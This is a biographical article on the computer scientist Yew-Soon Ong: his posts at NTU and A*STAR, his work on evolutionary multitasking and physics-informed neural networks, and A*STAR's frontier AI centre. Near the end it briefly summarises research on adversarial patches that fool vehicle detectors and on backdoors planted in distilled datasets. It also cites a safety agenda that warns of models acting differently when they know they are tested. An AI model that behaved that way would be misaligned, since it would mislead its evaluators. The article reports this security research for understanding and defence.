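# Yew-Soon Ong: his research and career at NTU and A*STAR

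## Education and posts at Nanyang Technological University

Yew-Soon Ong, also written Ong Yew Soon, is a Singaporean computer scientist known for his work in evolutionary computation, a branch of artificial intelligence that bases its search methods on natural selection. He is Yidan Professor in Artificial Intelligence at Nanyang Technological University, Singapore (NTU), where he earned his first degrees and has taught since 2002. He is also Distinguished AI Fellow at the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR) and has a joint professorship at the National Institute of Education, the teacher-training institute within NTU. Two older titles are probably more familiar to readers: President's Chair Professor in Computer Science at NTU and Chief Artificial Intelligence Scientist of A*STAR. He held both from 2019 to 2026, according to A*STAR's *Prof Ong Yew Soon*. Some web pages,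 including an older version of his NTU homepage, still list them as current.

NTU is a public research university that had 33,500 students at the end of 2017, according to Singtel (2017). A*STAR is Singapore's main public research agency, and its task is to bring university research into industry. At the end of 2017, it oversaw 18 research bodies in the biomedical sciences, physical sciences and engineering.

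Most of Ong's work is based on evolutionary algorithms. Suppose an engineer wants a wing with as little drag as possible for a given lift. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate shapes, scores each one in a simulation, keeps the better ones, and combines and slightly alters them to produce new candidates. After many rounds, the population usually contains far better wings than it began with, though none is guaranteed to be the best possible.

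### Degrees and the Southampton doctorate

Ong earned a bachelor's degree with first-class honours in electrical and electronics engineering at NTU in 1998, and a master's in the same subject in 1999. His CV at NTU also lists early jobs as an engineering assistant at General Motors in Singapore (1995–1996) and as a software engineer at Singapore's defence science agency (1999–2000).

Ong did his doctorate at the Computational Engineering Design Center, part of the School of Engineering Sciences at the University of Southampton in England. British Aerospace and Rolls-Royce sponsored him through a University Technology Partnership, in which companies pay for university research in fields they need. EPSRC, the British research council for engineering and the physical sciences, also contributed to his scholarship.

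The sponsors help to explain the subject. Makers of aircraft and engines test designs in simulations that take a lot of time and computing power, so a search method that needs thousands of trials is of little use to them unless each trial can be made less demanding. Ong's *Artificial intelligence technologies in complex engineering design* (2002) addressed this problem using machine learning and records of earlier designs.

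The year to cite for Ong's thesis is 2002, which is the date Southampton gives and the year he finished according to his CV. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, dates the doctorate to 2003, perhaps because the university conferred the degree the year after he finished the thesis. The CV also has a one-year discrepancy. It lists him as a research scholar at Southampton from 1999 to 2002 but dates his scholarship from 2000 to 2003.

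### From temporary lecturer to named chairs

NTU hired Ong as a temporary assistant professor in 2002 and as a regular assistant professor in 2003. He became associate professor in April 2008 and full professor in September 2015. He also held short visiting professorships at the University of Birmingham in the winter of 2003–04, at the Honda Research Institute Europe in Offenbach, Germany, in the summer of 2005, at the University of Nottingham in December 2006, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2007. The Honda institute later became one of his long-standing research partners.

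Full professor is the highest ordinary academic rank. A university may also award a named chair, a professorship with its own title and dedicated funding, which does not change the holder's rank. Such chairs honour their holders and help universities keep people whom others might hire away. In NTU's *Faculty Chair Professorships* (2019), Subra Suresh, then the university's president, described them as a tool to "attract, nurture, recognise and retain" staff.

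Ong received his President's Chair as one of 50 that Suresh announced at a university-wide meeting on 26 March 2019. They were the first under a plan, set out in August 2018, for up to 100 new chairs over five years. Outside gifts and matching endowment funds paid for the chairs, and the provost's office vetted the nominations. According to NTU's published list, 28 of the 50 went to full professors and 22 to staff in early or middle career. Six went to members of Ong's school, including Ong and Miao Chunyan, who both became President's Chair in Computer Science on the same day. Several people can therefore hold the same title at once, and nobody inherits it from a predecessor. NTU (2026) counts a President's Chair among its highest academic distinctions, and the president and provost review the appointments themselves. Ong's began on 1 April 2019, a month before A*STAR made him its chief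 AI scientist.

The Chen Yidan Foundation is the sole donor for the Yidan Professorship, which Ong took up in 2026. The foundation pledged S$6 million to the university on 3 December 2024. Its founder, Charles Chen Yidan, co-founded the Chinese internet company Tencent and set up the Yidan Prize for education. The gift also pays for curriculum development, research grants to NTU staff, exchanges and internships that link students in Singapore and China, and an education forum that NTU (2024) plans to hold in China from 2027. NTU did not publish how much of the gift goes to the chair. For comparison, six months before the pledge, NTU (2024) had announced a gift of S$3 million from the venture capitalist Tan Lip-Bu for one professorship in AI.

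NTU presented the Yidan chair as a way of drawing leading researchers to Singapore. It advertised for "two global leaders" in AcademicJobs' *Nanyang Technological University, Singapore Jobs*, one for the Yidan chair and one for the chair that Tan had paid for. But the Yidan chair went to Ong, who had been on the staff for more than twenty years. He had also sat on the panel on AI in education with Chen, the donor, on the day of the gift. The choice fits the chair's remit. NTU's *List of Professorships in Alphabetical Order (T–Z)* lists the holder's role as shaping the university's programmes in AI and in AI for education, and Ong's joint post at the National Institute of Education covers the second of these.

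### Chair of the School of Computer Science and Engineering

Soon after he became full professor, Ong also became chair, or head, of the school he taught in. It took the name School of Computer Science and Engineering in April 2016, shortly after he began, and has since become part of the College of Computing and Data Science, which NTU set up in 2024. During his term the school opened an Innovation Lab and, in 2018, launched a bachelor's degree in data science and artificial intelligence with the School of Physical and Mathematical Sciences. NTU considers it one of the world's first undergraduate AI degrees.

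The official accounts disagree on when he stepped down. NTU's *Prof Ong Yew Soon* gives July 2018, A*STAR's *Professor Ong Yew Soon* and his CV give August 2018, and his homepage gives 2019. The 2019 date looks wrong, or at best loosely rounded, because Miao Chunyan was already chair of the school when NTU announced the named professorships in March 2019. July and August are about equally plausible, and he may have left at the turn of the month. It is also unclear whether he started in January or February 2016.

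NTU also credits Ong with lifting the university to the top of the rankings in AI research. The claim warrants caution because it is an employer's praise for its own manager, and because two and a half years is a short time to move a ranking based on citations, which papers take years to collect. Much of the work that counted in those years must have been under way before he took over. The degree programme and the Singtel laboratory, which also dates from his term, are easier to tie to him.

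### The centres and joint laboratories

Ong has led or co-led five research bodies at NTU. Companies and government agencies co-funded three of them. Their budgets are large, and Ong did not have sole control over any of these budgets.

Ong was deputy director of the Emerging Research Laboratory from 2005 to June 2008. On 1 July 2008 he became director of the Centre for Computational Intelligence, which he ran until January 2015. He held this post for most of his time as associate professor. Computational intelligence covers evolutionary algorithms, neural networks and related methods, so this was the centre closest to his own research.

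**The data analytics programme of the Rolls-Royce@NTU Corporate Lab.** On 23 July 2013, Rolls-Royce, one of the companies behind Ong's doctorate, launched a joint laboratory with NTU and the National Research Foundation, a department of the Singapore prime minister's office that funds research. The three partners contributed a total of S$75 million. The laboratory was the first under a national scheme for placing company laboratories inside universities. More than 300 researchers and technical experts have worked there, according to NTU's *About Us*, and it has trained at least 150 full-time research staff and 40 doctoral students.

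Ong led one of the laboratory's programmes, Data Analytics and Complex Systems, from August 2013. Such work aims to extract information from equipment and industrial processes early enough for operators to act on it. The programme's share of the S$75 million is not public. According to AviationPros' *Rolls-Royce and NTU Extend their Research Partnership with New S$88 Million Investment*, the laboratory ran 53 projects in its first five years, ranging from power electronics to repair and manufacturing. NTU's summary of that phase groups the research under electrical power, manufacturing and repair, and computational engineering, with no separate heading for data analytics. Data analytics became one of five core areas in the second phase, which had S$88 million and ran from 2019 to 2024. Ong had left by then. His CV and A*STAR's older profile date the end of his role to 2016, and his homepage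 dates it to 2017.

**SIMTech-NTU Joint Lab on Complex Systems.** Ong's CV gives the same date, August 2013, for this smaller laboratory, which NTU set up with the Singapore Institute of Manufacturing Technology (SIMTech), an A*STAR institute. It gave Ong a working relationship with A*STAR almost six years before the agency appointed him to its staff.

The laboratory studied factories and supply chains. NTU's *AI for Advanced Manufacturing* (2021) describes three problems it aimed to address: companies overstock because they cannot predict demand, repeated last-minute changes disrupt their schedules, and machines stand idle during maintenance and setup. The researchers used simulations of many interacting agents, machine learning, and search methods that balance several goals at once. The laboratory also trained doctoral students. *PhD Programme for January 2018 Intake at SIMTech-NTU Joint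 Laboratory* (Su, 2017) offered full funding through an A*STAR scholarship for Singapore students and the Singapore International Graduate Award for those from abroad, and included evolutionary optimization among its topics. Ong is listed as "Director" of the laboratory in his CV and as co-director in his NTU and A*STAR profiles. Co-director seems more accurate, since the laboratory belonged to both institutions.

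NTU funded the Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (DSAIR) itself. At the launch in 2017, it promised about S$8 million over three years and a staff of 60 scientists and researchers, OpenGov Asia reported. According to NTU's profile of Ong, he was the founding director, but at the launch he shared the lead with Chee Yeow Meng, who chaired the School of Physical and Mathematical Sciences. That school also took part in the new AI degree a year later.

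One early project used LED lights to sense how many people were in a room or cars were on a road, so that air-conditioning or traffic signals could adjust. Another let people with no programming experience build games by dragging and dropping, while software wrote the code. In others, graduate students worked with PayPal on fraud and credit risk, and NTU researchers worked with the chipmaker NVIDIA on a model for finding bugs in software. By July 2019, Ong told an NTU interviewer, he was most excited about a project with the Association for People with Special Needs on how AI could help teachers, therapists and parents of children who have difficulty with language and social skills.

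His dates at DSAIR are less certain than those at the school. Of the two biographies on his current NTU homepage, one says he directed the centre from 2017 to 2020 and the other from 2016 to 2022. His CV gives "2016-Present". The centre's launch date and three years of funding both support 2017 to 2020. The 2016 start may include time he spent preparing the centre, but there is no similar explanation for the 2022 end date. He was certainly director in March 2019, when NTU gave him that title in a list of its new chairs.

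Singtel, Singapore's largest telecommunications company, signed the agreement for the Singtel Cognitive and Artificial Intelligence Lab for Enterprises (SCALE@NTU) on 4 December 2017, while Ong was chair of NTU's school of computer science. Singtel, NTU and the National Research Foundation committed S$42.4 million to the laboratory over five years. About 100 researchers from the company and the university were to work there, and another 200 engineers and students were to train there. It was the first corporate laboratory that the school led on the university's side, and NTU calls Ong instrumental in setting it up. According to NTU, Singtel's technology services arm, NCS, led the work on the company's side and turned the research into products.

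The first of three themes was using data as it arrives, and not only past behaviour, to predict what customers will want. The second was using sensors to monitor the condition of buildings, lifts or roads, so that owners repair them when needed instead of on a fixed schedule. Ong himself spoke about the third, "edge" computing, which means analysing data at or near the sensor that collects it. He gave the example of a network of surveillance cameras that recognise the same person from different angles in real time. The cameras analyse the video themselves because sending it all to a central server would use an enormous amount of bandwidth.

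Ong's title at SCALE@NTU also varies. He is director from 2017 to 2025 in one of the biographies on his homepage and co-director in the other. NTU's *Scaling up to the future* (2018), an article from the laboratory's first months, lists two co-directors, Ong and his colleague Cong Gao, a data science specialist who led the work on customers. The article is the better source for how the laboratory began because it dates from that time and names both men. Ong may have become sole director later. The 2025 end date implies that his work there continued beyond the original five-year agreement, which would have expired around the end of 2022.

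## Research on evolutionary search that learns

The computing time that simulations required and the difficulty of choosing a search method motivated Ong's early research. OPTIONS, the design software he used at Southampton, offered 31 search routines, and engineers had little way of knowing which would suit a new wing or hull. In his thesis, Ong noted that engineers tended to stick to a few familiar routines whatever the problem, and that they ignored or threw away much of the data their searches produced. He used that data to address both problems.

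### Choosing a search method

Ong's first method picked the routine before the search began. He took 729 versions of a wing problem, where the aim was low drag for a 220-seat airliner, and 625 versions of a ship problem, where the aim was low resistance for a frigate. The wing versions differed in cruising height, speed and fuel load, and the ship versions differed in hull volume and shape. He ran all 31 routines on them and used two-thirds of the results to build an "advisor". It combined learned if-then rules, which matched routines to problems, with a simpler rule that recommended whichever routine did best on average.

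He tested the advisor on the remaining third, using a scale on which 1 is the best possible score. For speed on the wings, it scored 0.94, against 0.10 for picking a routine at random and 0.59 for always using the routine known for speed. The quality of the finished wing improved only slightly, to 0.70 from 0.68 for the best fixed rule Ong compared it with. On ship hulls, quality improved much more, from 0.75 to 0.96.

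The advisor's weakness was the preparation it needed. Running 31 routines on hundreds of sample problems is feasible only if each evaluation is quick, and a change in the design constraints could make the results obsolete. Ong therefore made the choice of routine part of the search itself.

For this he used a memetic algorithm, an evolutionary algorithm with local search added. Evolution explores widely but can be slow to reach the exact optimum. Local search improves one candidate in small steps, so it converges quickly but easily gets stuck on a mediocre solution. In *A Tutorial for Competent Memetic Algorithms*, Krasnogor and Smith (2005) trace the name to Moscato in 1989 and the idea behind it to Richard Dawkins's "meme", a unit of cultural evolution. In a memetic algorithm, the memes are strategies for improving candidates.

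Memetic algorithms usually relied on one local search throughout. Ong and his supervisor, Andy Keane, used a pool of several and called the approach meta-Lamarckian learning. Lamarck believed that parents pass on traits they acquire during life. Similarly, a candidate that local search has improved goes back into the population and passes its improvements on. Ong and Keane (2004), in *Meta-Lamarckian learning in memetic algorithms*, brought the idea to journal readers two years after the thesis. The version that Ong preferred works like this:

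1. Each local search in the pool gets one turn at improving a candidate.
2. The algorithm gives each local search a reward. When lower scores are better, the formula is

   reward = (b / c) × |p − c| / r

   where p is the candidate's score before the local search, c is its score afterwards, r is the number of evaluations the local search used, and b is the best score found so far by the whole search.
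3. For the next candidate, the algorithm spins a weighted roulette wheel on which each local search has a share in proportion to its rewards.
4. The improved candidate replaces the old one, and the new reward changes the shares.

Suppose the best score so far is 3. Method A takes a candidate from 10 to 6 in 40 evaluations, so its reward is (3/6) × (4/40) = 0.05. Method B takes a similar candidate from 10 to 4 but needs 100 evaluations, so its reward is (3/4) × (6/100) = 0.045. If these are the only two methods, A has about a 53% chance of being chosen next. B is still chosen regularly and can overtake A if A stops making quick gains.

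Ong tested a pool of nine local searches on three standard mathematical functions, averaging over 20 runs. One method, by Fletcher, was the fastest on a smooth bowl but very poor on the two more rugged functions. The learning version found the bottom of the bowl after about 7,200 evaluations, while a plain genetic algorithm (a common type of evolutionary algorithm) had not found it after 40,000. On a rippled bowl called the Griewank function, the learning version's average error, in the thesis's scaled units, was 2.80, compared with 3.45 for the best single local search and 15,700 for the plain genetic algorithm. On the airliner wing, the learning version did about as well as the best single local search, while the local search that had been best on Griewank did very badly.

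The method protects against a bad choice of local search, but it does not clearly outperform a good one. It also slows progress early on, because the search has to try the poor methods too. After 1,000 evaluations on Griewank, the error with a pool of 25 methods was 17 times the error with a pool of two. This is a drawback for an engineer who can run only a few hundred simulations.

### Replacing simulations with surrogate models

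To reduce the number of simulations, Ong used surrogate models, which are fast approximations learned from simulations the search has already run. With twenty or more design variables, the data are usually too sparse for a single surrogate to cover the whole range of possible designs. When Ong tried a single surrogate on test functions, the search soon stalled. He therefore had the algorithm fit a small, temporary surrogate around each candidate, using perhaps a hundred of the nearest designs with known results. The algorithm then runs the local search on this surrogate and checks the resulting point with a real simulation.

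The algorithm also has to decide how far from the candidate to trust the surrogate. After each check it computes

ρ = actual improvement / predicted improvement

If ρ, the ratio of actual to predicted improvement, is below 0.25, the algorithm shrinks the trusted region to a quarter of its size. If ρ is between 0.25 and 0.75, the region stays the same. If ρ is above 0.75 and the local search reached the edge of the region, the algorithm doubles the region. For example, if the surrogate predicts that drag will fall by 0.4 and the simulation gives a fall of 0.05, ρ is 0.125, and the next step has to stay much closer to known designs. A bad surrogate can waste simulations, but it cannot make the algorithm accept a bad design as a good one, because the algorithm compares real simulation results before it replaces a candidate.

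Ong tested this on the same airliner wing, with an airflow program that took about 11 minutes per design. The standard genetic algorithm reduced the drag measure to 2.63 after 1,800 simulations, or about 330 hours of computing. With surrogates, the search reached that value after about 250 simulations, or 46 hours, and its best run reached 2.404, the lowest value then known for this problem. Today's computers would run both searches much faster, so the sevenfold reduction is more useful than the hours, though it is an average of only three runs on one wing. Ong used the ship hulls only for the earlier advisor, not to test surrogates or meta-Lamarckian learning.

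### Memetic computation and evolutionary multitasking

Meta-Lamarckian learning and the surrogates learn within a single run, and the search normally starts from nothing on the next problem, even though an engineering firm often has to solve many similar problems. In his later work, Ong studied how to carry what a search has learned from one problem to another, which led him from memetic algorithms to the wider field of memetic computation. Neri and Cotta (2012), in *Memetic algorithms and memetic computing optimization*, describe this field as the study of structures, such as combinations of simple agents and memes, whose interactions can solve problems. Here a meme can be any piece of knowledge that a search can reuse, not just a local search.

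The best-known result is the multifactorial evolutionary algorithm (MFEA), which Abhishek Gupta, Ong and Liang Feng published in 2016. It solves several optimization problems, or "tasks", at once with one population. In *Evolutionary Multitasking for Single-objective Continuous Optimization* (2017), Da, Ong and colleagues class MFEA as memetic computation, although the version they tested has no separate local search and so is not a memetic algorithm in the narrower sense.

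The tasks first need a shared search space. Every candidate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, long enough for the task with the most variables, and each task converts the numbers to its own range. For example, 0.92 becomes 42 in a task whose variables run from −50 to 50, and 420 in one whose variables run from −500 to 500.

The algorithm then has to compare candidates that are good at different things. It cannot compare their raw scores, because one task may measure weight and another cost. It uses ranks instead:

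- **Factorial rank** is a candidate's position in the population on a given task, with 1 the best.
- **Skill factor** is the task on which the candidate ranks highest.
- **Scalar fitness** is 1 divided by the candidate's rank on that task.

A candidate that ranks 3rd on task 1 and 40th on task 2 has skill factor 1 and scalar fitness 1/3. Its poor rank on task 2 does not lower its fitness. The best candidate for each task has scalar fitness 1, so the population keeps specialists in every task.

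Evaluating every candidate on every task would take a lot of computation, so the MFEA assigns each starting candidate to one task and evaluates it only on that task. A child takes its task from one of its parents, chosen at random if the parents have different tasks. After each round, the algorithm pools parents and children and keeps the fittest.

Knowledge passes between tasks when candidates with different skill factors produce offspring together. Two parents with the same skill factor can always combine, but parents with different skill factors do so only with a set probability, called the random mating probability. Otherwise, each produces a mutated copy of itself. The tasks would evolve separately at a probability of 0 and mix freely at 1. Da and colleagues set it to 0.3.

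Their benchmark has nine pairs of tasks, built from seven standard functions. The pairs vary in whether the best solutions to the two tasks coincide in the shared space, and in how similar the tasks are overall. To measure similarity, Da and colleagues ranked a million random points on both tasks and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They then compared the MFEA with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that solved each task separately. Both had the same settings and a total of 100,000 evaluations per pair. The table shows average scores over 20 runs for four of the pairs. Lower is better, and 0 is the best possible.

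| Pair of tasks | Rank correlation | MFEA | Separate searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank and Rastrigin | 1.00 | 0.37 and 194.7 | 0.91 and 410.4 |
| Ackley and Weierstrass | 0.07 | 20.0 and 19.4 | 5.0 and 13.2 |
| Ackley and Schwefel | 0.00 | 20.2 and 3,700 | 21.2 and 4,119 |
| Rastrigin and Sphere | 0.87 | 613.8 and 10.1 | 445.1 and 84.0 |

Multitasking cut both errors by more than half on the first pair, whose two tasks are as similar as possible. On the dissimilar Ackley and Weierstrass pair, it increased both errors and quadrupled the one for Ackley.

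Of the other two pairs, Ackley and Schwefel have almost no correlation, yet both improved slightly, probably because their best solutions lie at the same point in the shared space (about 0.92 for every variable). Rastrigin and Sphere are highly similar, but Sphere improved while Rastrigin got worse. Da and colleagues still count this pair as a success because they add up the results for both tasks. By their measure, multitasking gave better results on seven of the nine pairs, and when each task is counted separately, on 14 of 18 tasks.

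### Negative transfer and practical use

Harm of the kind seen on Ackley and Weierstrass is called negative transfer. Combining only related tasks could prevent it, but Osaba, Martinez and Del Ser (2021) point out in *Evolutionary Multitask Optimization* that in many practical settings nobody can tell how related two tasks are without solving them first. The benchmark has the same difficulty, because its similarity measure takes a million sample points, ten times the number of evaluations allowed for solving both tasks.

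Osaba and colleagues develop multitasking algorithms themselves and think the field is promising, but they have other doubts about the evidence. Most experiments use a handful of tasks that the researchers already know are related. Gains may shrink when there are many varied tasks, and it is unclear when anyone would need to solve thousands at once. They also want researchers to report how they tuned every algorithm in a comparison, explain why the settings are fair, and test whether the differences are statistically significant.

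The 2017 benchmark gives both algorithms the same settings. This is a good way to isolate the effect of sharing, but it doesn't show whether the MFEA beats the best specialised method for a single task. Da and colleagues treat matching such methods as a long-term goal.

Ong's group responded to negative transfer with MFEA-II, which learns during the run how much to transfer. Gupta, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Half a Dozen Real-World Applications of Evolutionary Multitasking, and More*, explain the idea with a mixture of probability distributions. New candidates for task i come from

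w_i1 p_1(x) + w_i2 p_2(x) + … + w_iK p_K(x)

where K is the number of tasks, p_j(x) describes where the current candidates for task j lie, and the weights w_ij add up to 1. If candidates from task j do well on task i, the weight w_ij goes up. If they do badly, it falls towards zero, and task i relies more on its own candidates.

One test used a simulated cart with two upright poles. A small neural network had to push the cart back and forth so that neither pole fell. The long pole was 1 metre, and the problem gets harder as the short pole approaches that length. For short poles of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 metres, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm succeeded in 27%, 0% and 0% of runs. MFEA-II, solving all three tasks together, succeeded in 47%, 37% and 17%, so even the easiest task benefited from being solved alongside the harder ones.

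But the hardest task did better, at 27%, when MFEA-II combined it with only the middle task. Unless that difference is due to chance, the learned weights did not prevent all interference. Osaba and colleagues similarly worry that adaptive methods in general have little information early in a run about which tasks are related.

Results from applications are more encouraging. Gupta and colleagues describe a study of two moulding processes for the same glass-fibre disk, which share three design parameters. For one process, multitasking needed about 1,000 simulations to match the result of a separate search with 2,000. In another study, researchers designed a pick-up truck, a sedan and a hatchback together and got up to 38.95% less drag than with a single-task search on the same computing budget. In a third, researchers simultaneously trained 2,000 versions of a six-legged robot to walk, each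 with a different combination of leg lengths, which is one example of a use for thousands of tasks.

Ong's own group wrote this survey and chose the examples to showcase the method. In all three, the tasks are also variants of one another, so there was good reason to expect useful transfer. The examples are decent evidence for multitasking in firms that design families of similar products, but much weaker evidence for mixing unrelated problems. Ong and three co-authors have also proved that multitasking can converge faster under convexity conditions. However, convex problems have the least need for an evolutionary algorithm, because they have no false optima where a search can get stuck.

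### Physics-informed neural networks

Some of Ong's recent work again addresses the amount of computation that simulations require. The surrogates in his thesis learned only from completed simulations, whereas a physics-informed neural network (PINN) also learns from the equations that govern the system. For example, a PINN might take a position and a time as inputs and output the temperature there. *Evolutionary Optimization of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Wong, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which Ong co-wrote, argues for training such networks with evolutionary algorithms.

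Training aims to minimize a total error, or loss:

L = λ_physics L_physics + λ_data L_data

L_data is the gap between the network's output and any known values. L_physics is how much the output violates the equations, starting conditions and boundary conditions. The λs set the balance between them. The physics term needs no measurements, because a computer can check the equations at any point.

Wong and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an equation for how something like heat spreads while a current carries it along:

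α du/dx − d²u/dx² = 0

Here u is the quantity, x is position and α is a constant. An ordinary neural network trained on five known values matched all five but got the rest of the curve wrong. A PINN trained on the same five values learned the correct curve. A PINN can also learn the curve without any known values, by checking the equation at 1,000 points.

Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) are hard to train. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the network in whatever direction reduces the loss. In a PINN, the parts of the loss can differ by orders of magnitude and conflict with each other, so training can get stuck on a solution that violates the physics. Evolutionary algorithms are less prone to this because they explore many solutions at once. Wong and colleagues suggest using evolution for the broad search and gradient descent for the fine adjustments.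 Memetic algorithms divide the search in the same way.

Wong and colleagues also want to use evolution to make PINNs easier to reuse. Most PINNs solve one version of an equation and may need retraining if the starting conditions change. They propose using an evolutionary algorithm to search for network configurations that gradient descent can quickly adapt to many versions. They cite some early successes but found only a handful of studies on evolutionary training of PINNs. They also acknowledge that training difficulties still prevent PINNs from replacing established simulation methods.

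## Chief Artificial Intelligence Scientist at A*STAR, 2019 to 2026

A*STAR appointed Ong Chief Artificial Intelligence Scientist on 1 May 2019, and he kept his chair at NTU. He did much of his recent work on physics-informed neural networks while holding both positions. The A*STAR post was almost certainly not full-time, because he also directed DSAIR and co-directed two joint laboratories.

### What the office involved

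A*STAR has published very little about the job. Its profiles of Ong describe his achievements but not his duties, staff or budget. They mention no predecessor, so it is unclear whether the agency created the post for him. The closest thing to a job description is a sentence in A*STAR's announcement *Clarivate's List of Highly Cited Researchers 2025*, which credits him with "a pivotal role in shaping national AI research efforts" and with being instrumental in establishing the agency's Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR).

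This praise comes from his employer, and "pivotal" is hard to check. The clearest example of his national work is *New Foundations of AI*, a study of the long-term scientific and engineering foundations of AI that Singapore should consider investing in. Ong led the team, which was also asked to review technologies that could support these foundations, suggest research topics and applications, and consider how the research might contribute to a sustainable economy. The team's role was to advise, though such a study can influence what a government funds. SAENG's *Newsletter June 2025* (2025), from Singapore's academy of engineering, credits Ong with leading a "General AI study" under the National Research Foundation, which is probably the same work.

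His other national roles were advisory too. A*STAR lists him as a scientific adviser to the foundation's Singapore Digital Economy Initiative and as a member of the management and scientific committee of AI Singapore, the national AI programme.

That committee seat makes it easy to confuse Yew-Soon Ong with AI Singapore's chief scientist, Luke Ong, another NTU professor. Luke Ong joined NTU in August 2022 and is responsible for AI Singapore's fundamental research, according to SICW's *Speaker*, a biography for the Singapore International Cyber Week conference. Since May 2024 he has also been founding dean of the college where Yew-Soon Ong works. NTU's provost, Christian Wolfrum, was appointed to lead AI Singapore, according to CNA's *NTU provost Christian Wolfrum appointed to lead Singapore's national AI programme* (2026).

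Nor did Ong run CFAR. Ivor Tsang was its director when it opened and still leads it, while Ong was its adviser.

### The Centre for Frontier AI Research

CFAR does what A*STAR calls "use-inspired basic research", which is fundamental work on AI chosen with practical problems in mind. A*STAR established the centre in 2022 and held the opening ceremony on 7 December that year. Ong attended with Tsang and A*STAR's chief executive, Frederick Chew.

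A*STAR does not explain what Ong did to establish the centre. Most of the guests at the opening came from his field. Of the seven speakers A*STAR names on the closing panel, six were officers, journal editors or lecturers of the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society, the main professional body for evolutionary computation and related methods, and the seventh was a colleague from NTU.

The centre now publishes on a much wider range of subjects. In 2026 it had 17 papers accepted at ICLR, 28 at ICML and 11 at NeurIPS, three of the leading machine learning conferences, according to A*STAR.

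Its research areas have changed twice since it opened. The table lists the nearest equivalents side by side, although A*STAR has not said that one area replaced another. The middle column comes from A*STAR's *Fundamental AI*.

| December 2022 | November 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence | Agentic super intelligence |
| Resilient and safe AI | Resilient and safe AI | Ethical and trustworthy AI |
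| Sustainable AI | Sustainable AI | AI for transdisciplinary science |
| (none) | Theory and optimisation in AI | Optimisation in AI |

Optimisation, Ong's own subject, had become a separate area by 2025, though it was not one at the opening. Sustainable AI covered both reducing the electricity use and carbon emissions of AI models and using AI to simulate environmental and climate problems. Only the simulation work has an obvious place in the 2026 list, under AI for science.

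The names in the top row sound more dramatic than the descriptions. In 2022, the centre's work on artificial general intelligence meant combining abilities such as object recognition and reasoning so that a model could cope with unexpected situations. A*STAR describes "agentic super intelligence" as AI agents that learn, reason, work together and keep improving to "amplify human expertise". The centre abbreviates this to ASI, which in AI safety usually stands for artificial superintelligence. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an international agenda for AI safety research, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level. CFAR's description of agentic super intelligence doesn't require that level of ability.

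#### Resilient and safe AI

This research area starts from a common weakness of machine learning. People train a model on one set of data, then use it on new data that may differ. Training keeps the model's average error low on data from a distribution P, but its users care about its error on data from a distribution Q. If P and Q are far apart, a low error on P guarantees little about the error on Q.

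A*STAR's *Research Focus* attributes such a shift to either a change in the setting where people use the model or an attack. An attacker might alter an input so that the model misreads it (an adversarial example) or tamper with the data the model learns from (data poisoning). A*STAR is most concerned about self-driving vehicles and automated diagnosis, where mistakes can be catastrophic.

Suppose a hospital has a model that reads scans correctly 95% of the time, but accuracy falls to 80% when a new scanner produces darker images. A robust model would have stayed near 95%, and this is what A*STAR means by "safe". "Resilient" presumably refers to the other aim it announced in 2022, that models should be able to recover from a shift. A resilient model might also drop to 80% at first but would then regain most of the loss, perhaps by adapting to a small batch of the new scans.

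Two of the centre's papers for AAAI-26, a large AI conference held in Singapore in January 2026, deal with attacks of this kind. A*STAR's *12 Papers Accepted at AAAI-26* summarises both:

- **MAGIC**, which Tsang co-wrote, uses three AI agents to create printed patches that deceive the vision systems of cars. One agent designs the patch, another decides where in the street scene to put it, and the third reviews the result and refines the attack. The patches worked against two well-known object detectors, YOLO and DETR, on a set of driving images and in real scenes.
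- **Poisoned Distillation**, which the centre's deputy director, Joey Zhou, co-wrote, concerns "distilled" datasets, small synthetic sets that stand in for much larger ones in training. An attacker can intercept a distilled set on its way to users, add a hidden backdoor and pass it on, without ever seeing the original data.

Both papers demonstrate attacks. They help defenders by exposing weaknesses, but neither summary describes a model that withstands the attack or recovers from it.

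Ong co-wrote three other papers on the list, and none of them is about attacks. One is about sharpening computer-generated views of 3D scenes, and another is about reconstructing soft objects from video and simulating how they move. The third, Scale-Net, trains a neural network to plan delivery routes for problems of different sizes and types. Scale-Net is the closest of the three to resilience, since the network has to handle some variation in its inputs, but it has more in common with his earlier work on solving related problems together. The papers from one conference are a small sample, but they are a reason not to credit Ong personally with all of the centre's safety work.

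The 2026 heading, ethical and trustworthy AI, is broader and vaguer than the 2022 version. A*STAR describes its aim as AI that is safe and transparent, takes account of context, behaves responsibly and earns people's trust through practical results. The 2022 version implied that researchers could test a system by changing the data, measuring how far its performance falls and seeing whether it recovers. The new wording makes it harder to say what would count as failure.

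The new wording may suit AI agents better, however, because an agent can do harm even when its input data have not shifted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2025 agenda, sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. For example, "least privilege" means that an agent gets only the access it needs for its task, and "interruptibility" means that people can stop it while it is running. The paper also calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. A model could pass every data-shift test and still have more access than it needs, be impossible to interrupt, and behave differently when it knows it is being tested.

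### What Ong has said about AI

The aims above are the agency's, and Ong's own public comments are mostly about other things. His fullest interview is almost entirely optimistic. He gave it to NTU in July 2019, two months after he started at A*STAR, to mark his new university chair.

He talked most about education and emotions. His example from special education was IntelliK, a platform that lets people with little coding experience build mobile apps to help children with special needs manage their feelings. He wanted similar apps for everyone. In a "996 → 007" digital world, he said, people are often less aware of how regulating their feelings can improve their wellness. (The numbers are Chinese slang for working 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week and for being on call around the clock.) To support this, he cited Cohn and colleagues (2009), psychologists who found that positive emotions increase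 life satisfaction by building resilience. However, that finding does not show that an app can produce positive emotions.

He also hoped for educational games that respond to a player's mood. "Can machines look at you and understand your range of emotion states?" he asked, and he suggested that AI might one day sense things that humans cannot. He did not mention the privacy of the people whose feelings such software would read.

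Ong placed deep learning in a line of inventions that began with the wheel and included Babbage's mechanical computer and the transistor. He called the recent pace of progress unprecedented and attributed it to computing power, data and algorithms. One of his examples was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go.

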